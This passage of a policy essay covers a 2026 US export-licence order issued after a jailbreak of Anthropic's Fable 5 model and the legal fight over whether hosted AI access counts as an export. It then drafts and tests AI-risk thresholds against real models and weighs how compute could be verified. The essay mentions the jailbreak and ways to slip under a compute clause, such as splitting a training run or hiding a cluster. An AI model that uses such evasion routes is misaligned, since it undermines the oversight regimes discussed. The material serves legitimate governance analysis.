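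The hardest case for a developer test is when many small developers can build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies would then be insufficient, and that they have no very good answer. Large companies are sensible targets for duties about security, staff and disclosure, because they have the most worth stealing and the most staff to supervise, but a ban on a dangerous kind of model should apply regardless of its owner's income.

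### The licence order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

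At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either of two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter gave no reason for the restriction and no end date, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes.

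The order did not bar American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its own foreign employees also lost access.

| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | More than 100 listed US institutions |
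| 1 July | The general public | The listed institutions, with talks about others |

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the institutions on an attached list, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, Mythos 5 was available while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, was not. This is understandable because the government knew who would be using Mythos.

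The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again.

The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The jailbreak also produced one program to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could write the same program. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable.

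If Anthropic's tests are right, the order blocked Fable for an ability that people could get elsewhere. The tests do not show how much more of Mythos's ability a better jailbreak might have released, which was arguably the greater worry. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

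The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The department had sent similar notices to Nvidia and AMD in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such notices usually concern particular foreign buyers. No earlier notice had applied to every foreigner, including those in the United States.

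The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every country on that basis.

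Both provisions depend on there being an export. When someone abroad uses Fable, the model stays on a server and only an answer travels. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control:

- **The weights**, another name for a model's parameters. They fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so this control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including people who might have fixed the problem.
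- **Dangerous answers**, such as instructions for a cyberattack. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which some answers might be.
- **Any access to the running model.** This matches the order's effect, but has the weakest support in past practice.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against the broadest view of what counts as an export. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release unless it reveals the underlying technology. Fable users do not see its weights or code. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the department's website.

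The government's best reply is that repeated access to Fable may reveal much of what its weights contain if a foreign laboratory can train a model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original program from object code, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since distillation may be a much more practical way to copy an ability than this kind of reconstruction.

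In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The November 2026 rule on rented chips avoided that question by requiring a licence to supply the chips.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down, but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and another company could bring a new challenge.

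### Model weights and free speech

A future order forbidding a developer to publish weights would raise the question of whether weights are speech, as a judge treated encryption source code in the Bernstein case. Programmers write source code partly for one another to read, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, which makes them look more like a machine part. However, researchers study published weights and build on them, so publishing them communicates something.

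*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban and prove that the film was unprotected. The June letter contained no deadline for a decision and left it to others to sue.

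A model's answers are easier to defend as speech, since people read them. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that they are speech and not conduct. If courts agreed, the government could still restrict some answers, but it would need a stronger justification than it offers for most export controls. An order that in practice cut off American readers would be especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

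### What naming a model gains and loses

Naming a model is fast. The government acted three days after the release, whereas the Novichok amendment came more than two years after Salisbury. Officials did not have to estimate anyone's compute or agree on a pass mark, and Anthropic could not dispute which company's product the order meant. This speed is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous only after its release.

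The order's effects were much less precise than its wording. It was meant to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, but it also shut out hospitals, programmers and American companies because the supplier could not check users' nationality that quickly. A drafter who names a model should also consider whether the supplier can apply the order only to the people it targets.

A rule that names a model gives other developers little warning. A company reading the order could not have worked out whether its next model was at risk. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department what standards it had applied, whether other models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

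Singling out one company also invites suspicion about the motive. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the export bureau's head, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own risk assessment and had not needed review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Even if the motive was proper, the order came in a private letter without reasons, so Anthropic had no way to show that a rival's model deserved the same treatment, or that neither did.

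Naming a model also makes it unclear which successors an order covers. One passage of the letter named "Claude Mythos 5" and "Claude Fable 5", while another required a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models". By September Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. Under the narrower wording, a new version number might have been enough to put a model outside the order, while the broader wording might have covered every later Fable model, however safe. Neither would have covered a differently named model that another company had distilled from Fable. A drafter could extend the order to any model derived from the named model's weights or trained mainly on its answers, but would then need records of where training data came from.

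Restricting a model by name works worst when the model is open-weight, because nobody can recall the copies. Such a letter could not have restricted Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that Anthropic found could repeat the disputed results.

The possibility of being named can still influence companies that no letter mentions. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government their models for up to 30 days before release, and Kessler observed that companies now knew what could happen if they did not cooperate. By August the administration was regularly holding back releases on unspecified criteria, according to *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s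 New De Facto AI* that in October the government had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Mayer Brown suggests that officials could turn an emergency order into a general rule once they know which technical features worry them. They could publish a control in a temporary category that export law reserves for new technologies. Listings normally expire after a year unless the government renews them, so it would have time to write a permanent definition and a reason to finish it.

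An AI agreement could name models temporarily in the same way. A joint technical body might suspend the release of a named model for 30 days, give its reasons to the developer and both governments, and let the suspension lapse unless tests showed that the model met a condition that applied to everyone. The governments would have to agree on that condition beforehand, because otherwise either could name the other's models whenever it wanted to delay a competitor.

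## Drafting a definition and testing it: a worked example

Suppose two rival governments agree that nobody in either country may train a dangerous AI model without a licence from both. Their lawyers now have to define "dangerous". The agreement is invented, but the AI systems used as test cases for its wording are real.

### Settling the harm first

The lawyers start with the harm. They want to stop AI models from helping non-experts shut down essential services, such as hospitals and power grids, or make a biological agent that could kill many people. This leaves out fake videos, lost jobs and much else that worries governments. A clause about those would need different tests.

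The parties also settle what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Its developer has to apply for a licence, answer inspectors' questions and perhaps wait a few weeks. A dangerous model that the clause misses gets no review, so the parties should accept many unnecessary reviews to avoid one miss. They need a rough idea of how many, because this will affect every number they choose.

### The test set

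Before anyone writes a clause, each government should mark on a list of real systems which ones it wants the agreement to cover. The marks below are judgments, and another drafter could reasonably change some of them.

| System | Why it is in the set | Training compute (FLOP) | Cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Leading closed model | Undisclosed, almost certainly above 10^25 | Yes |
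| Kimi K3 | Strong open-weight model | About 2 × 10^25, on an assumption explained below | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | K3 after much more training | K3's total plus the later training | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Distilled model | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo | Small biological-design model | 1.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Large but outdated model | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Veo 3 | Large video generator | Probably above 10^25 | No |

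Epoch AI supplies the figure for Llama and the presumption about Veo 3. It also puts GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model than Astra, at 3.8 × 10^25. The other figures come from the formula of six operations per parameter per token. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token and learned from 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

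DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and distilled them into one. The figure leaves out that later work.

Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. At that size, its training would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many, training K3 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

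K3 gets a "yes" because anyone can download it and British and American testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own. V4-Flash gets a "yes" because an updated version, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. The two versions count as one system here, and the update is assumed to have added little compute.

Evo is the hardest to mark. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA. Researchers used models from the same family to write working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. But Evo's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, so one government might mark it "yes" and the other "no". The two governments would then have to decide whether they were worried about what Evo can do now or what someone could modify it to do.

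### Three drafts with one line each

The lawyers write three versions of the clause:

- **Compute:** no one may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a licence.
- **Capability:** no one may train, without a licence, a model that can exploit at least half the software flaws in a joint test.
- **Purpose:** no one may train a model in order to shut down essential services or cause mass deaths.

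This example uses Moonshot's test in place of the joint one because scores on it are available for several of the systems. Astra presumably passes, since it broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network in all 12 of its runs.

| System | Cover it? | Compute | Capability | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Probably caught | Missed (33.3%) | Missed |
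| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Probably caught | Caught (81%) | Missed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | Missed | Caught (85.7%) | Missed |
| Evo | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Llama 3.1-405B | No | Wrongly caught | Exempt | Exempt |
| Veo 3 | No | Probably wrongly caught | Exempt | Exempt |
| Errors | | 2 missed, 2 wrongly caught | 2 missed | 5 missed |

The compute draft misses both small models. Evo is typical of biology models in this respect, since Epoch AI searched in 2025 for any above 10^25 FLOP and found none. The draft wrongly covers Llama, partly because of the model's age. In 2024 a cautious government might well have wanted to review it, but the clause would keep catching models of that size long after they had become ordinary.

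Ranking models by training compute can also misjudge which is more capable. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and an Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

Whether a system just under the threshold is covered can depend on the counting rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so its initial training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. Counting the specialist training and distillation that followed would put it over if they took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a similar model could stay under the threshold by training on slightly less text.

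The capability draft has the fewest errors, but all three of its catches come after training, too late for a licence to train.

The purpose draft catches none of the systems because no developer in the set was trying to cause these harms. This result partly reflects the choice of systems, since the draft would catch a model that criminals trained to attack hospitals, and the set doesn't include one. Widening the clause to models "useful for" hacking or biology would catch Evo and probably Astra, along with a lot of ordinary security software.

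### A layered draft

Since each draft fails on different systems, the lawyers combine them:

1. No one may train, alter or use an AI model in order to shut down essential services or cause mass deaths. Anyone who learns that a model under their control is doing either must stop it.
2. A developer must notify a joint office before training a model with 10^24 FLOP or more, or 10^22 FLOP or more if the model learns mainly from biological sequences. The count includes the training of any model it builds on.
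3. The office tests notified models during training and before release. A developer needs a licence to continue training or to release a model that breaks into the office's well-defended network in at least three of 12 attempts. If the developer plans to publish the parameters, breaking into a weakly defended network is enough.
4. The office may call in any other model by name for up to 30 days of testing, and must give written reasons.
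5. The parties review all these figures every six months.

The compute threshold is ten times lower than before because a developer that crosses it only has to send a notice and allow tests. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counted 50 to 100 above 10^24. By these counts, the lower threshold would bring in 17 to 67 more models. Lowering it is worthwhile if the parties think missing one model like V4-Flash is worse than testing 67 others unnecessarily.

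The biology threshold had to be low too. The revoked American executive order set its threshold for biology models at 10^23 operations, about eight times the number used to train Evo.

The review takes place every six months because dangerous abilities quickly reach models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. If the parties met once a year, an ability that was new in a closed model at one meeting could be freely available well before the next.

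| System | Must notify? | Likely test result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Breaks into the well-defended network | Needs a licence |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Close to the mark on the weakly defended network | Probably needs a licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Breaks into the weakly defended network | Needs a licence |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | Probably breaks into the weakly defended network | Probably needs a licence |
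| Evo | Yes | The tests do not apply | Unresolved |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Yes | Fails | Cleared after testing |
| Veo 3 | Yes | Cannot attempt the tests | Cleared |

### What the layered draft still gets wrong

K3 is a closer case than it looks in the table, because on average it reached only step 17 of 32 in the AI Security Institute's weakly defended network. If "breaks into" means finishing every step, K3 might not need a licence. The lawyers could set the threshold at step 16, but K3 would exceed it by only one step, and they would have chosen that threshold only because they had seen K3's score.

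A clause adjusted until it sorts seven familiar systems correctly may still sort others wrongly. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and they guard against it by testing a model on examples that were not used to train it. Similarly, each government could keep a list of a few marked systems in a sealed envelope until the wording is finished, then test the clause on them once.

Evo shows a gap in the definition that a better threshold would not fix. Clause 3 contains only hacking tests, and the office could hardly test a biological model by making the pathogens it designs. The office might instead require a licence for any model trained on data from viruses that infect people. That rule would exempt Evo as released, but someone could later train it on such data with little compute.

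The layered draft also has an error that the single-line drafts did not. Because clause 2 counts the training of any model a developer builds on, a student who spends an afternoon adapting Kimi K3 to write poetry has to notify the office. Exempting anyone who adds less than 10^22 FLOP would fix this, but it would also exempt someone who restored the hacking skills that Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro, if that took less compute than the limit. The ban in clause 1 would still apply if that person meant to attack a hospital, but the office would have no warning.

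The tests are cheap to run. At the median cost in the AI Security Institute's trial, 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000, and 12 by the earlier GPT-6 Astra to about $5,100. The larger costs are skilled staff, delays to developers and new networks to replace the ones that models have beaten.

The number of models will also grow. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that more than 200 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, and the notice threshold in clause 2 is a hundred times lower.

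### What experts want from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a paper hosted by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, reports a survey of experts on choices like these. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 379 people to rate 98 statements on a scale from –2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers.

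| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Different kinds of threshold should do different jobs | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
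| There should be a single training compute threshold | –0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | –1.43 |

These answers broadly support a layered draft over a single line. Respondents also gave more weight to outside checks than to precision. Thirty-two percent were neutral on the statement that thresholds should be numerical, more than on any other statement.

The experts disagreed most about whether to use training compute at all. People from private companies leaned slightly against using it to select systems for scrutiny, averaging –0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The two groups also split over separate thresholds for open-weight models, averaging –0.42 and 0.52 respectively, so industry would probably resist the stricter threshold for such models in clause 3.

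The survey gives less support to licensing a model before training. Respondents strongly favoured checking before release whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.46), but were lukewarm about checking before training (0.46).

Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. Respondents also answered before most of the systems in the test set existed, and someone who has since watched a model break into a hardened network might answer differently.

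### Whether the other side can check

The lawyers can also test a draft against the experts' first demand, outside verification. For each quantity in the clause, they can ask whether a rival's inspectors could observe it without learning secrets. If the inspectors couldn't, each party will have to trust what the other reports.

Compute does best on this test, though not as well as its precision suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 technical methods for monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to practical use. Governments could already use site inspections, electricity monitoring and cloud companies' billing records. None of these requires an inspector to see a model's parameters or training data, but even together they give only an upper limit on training compute.

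Take a declared site with 1,000 H100 chips. If they run 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed for 90 days, the site can do:

1,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is enough to cross the notice threshold seven times. But the site may have been used only to answer customers' questions throughout that period, and electricity meter readings would not reveal this.

Software can help distinguish training from other work by patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of trials, it recognised training 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. If it misclassified other work at the same 5% rate, 1,000 non-training jobs would produce about 50 false alarms. Researchers have not systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their training.

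A developer could also split a run among cloud providers. According to one analysis, the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could in theory have passed for 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

An exact count would need a tamper-resistant meter on each chip. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the operator can access them through the chip's software. Chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and such meters would take about four more years to become widespread. Inspectors might instead have developers save snapshots during training, then rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust, but this method is still at the research stage.

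Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), describes a device that does not rely on either side's chips. It taps a computing cluster's network traffic and processes it so that both sides can check it later. This would give inspectors evidence about a declared cluster, but the device is not designed to help find undeclared ones.

Undeclared clusters are the weakest point of any compute clause. If a threshold is lowered, Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known sites and tracking of new chips to keep working. Detection of hidden sites would fail first. They cannot rule out even a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is actively concealing it.

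Outsiders can at least check whether a declaration is plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use. If a company declared only a tenth of its estimated capacity, it would need to explain the difference, though the estimate would not show what it had trained.

| What the clause measures | What a rival can see now | What a firm answer would require |
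|---|---|---|
| Compute | Declared sites, chips, electricity use and running hours | Job records, or samples of the training to rerun |
| Capability | An open-weight model, or whatever a closed developer publishes | Use of the closed model with its safeguards off |
| Purpose | Advertising, contracts and known customers | Internal plans and messages, which might still mislead |

The comparison supports the order of the layers. Inspectors can check compute roughly without learning much else, so compute is a suitable test for who must notify. Capability tests reveal more and need the developer's cooperation, so the office should reserve them for models that have already met the notice threshold or that it has called in by name. Purpose is the hardest to observe, so clause 1 will mostly help to punish people after an attack or a leak.

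Clause 2 is also hard to verify because it makes developers report FLOP, which inspectors cannot yet measure directly. The lawyers could add a duty to declare every site above a certain number of chips and to keep records of what ran there. If the records did not satisfy the inspectors, the operator would have to switch the chips off until the records did. Inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without learning any secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a whole site as the last resort when other checks fail.

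### A checklist for judging a draft

- Write the harm in one sentence. Have each party mark the same real systems separately, and settle any disagreement about the harm before arguing over numbers.
- Work out what happens on the day a model crosses each line, and whether anyone can correct a mistake afterward.
- For every number, find the nearest real system on each side and calculate how small a change would move it across.
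- Give the draft to someone whose job is to build a dangerous model that it does not cover. Splitting a run, starting from another company's model and removing the skills on the test are obvious first attempts.
- Look for harmless people who would have to file something, including students and hobbyists.
- Beside each quantity, write who measures it, with what existing instrument, and which secrets they would see. If the instrument does not exist yet, write down what the parties will use until it does.
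- Check what applies if the parties miss a review date, the testers have to stop work or two laboratories disagree.
- Run the finished wording once on systems that its authors did not use to choose the numbers, and publish the errors along with the text.
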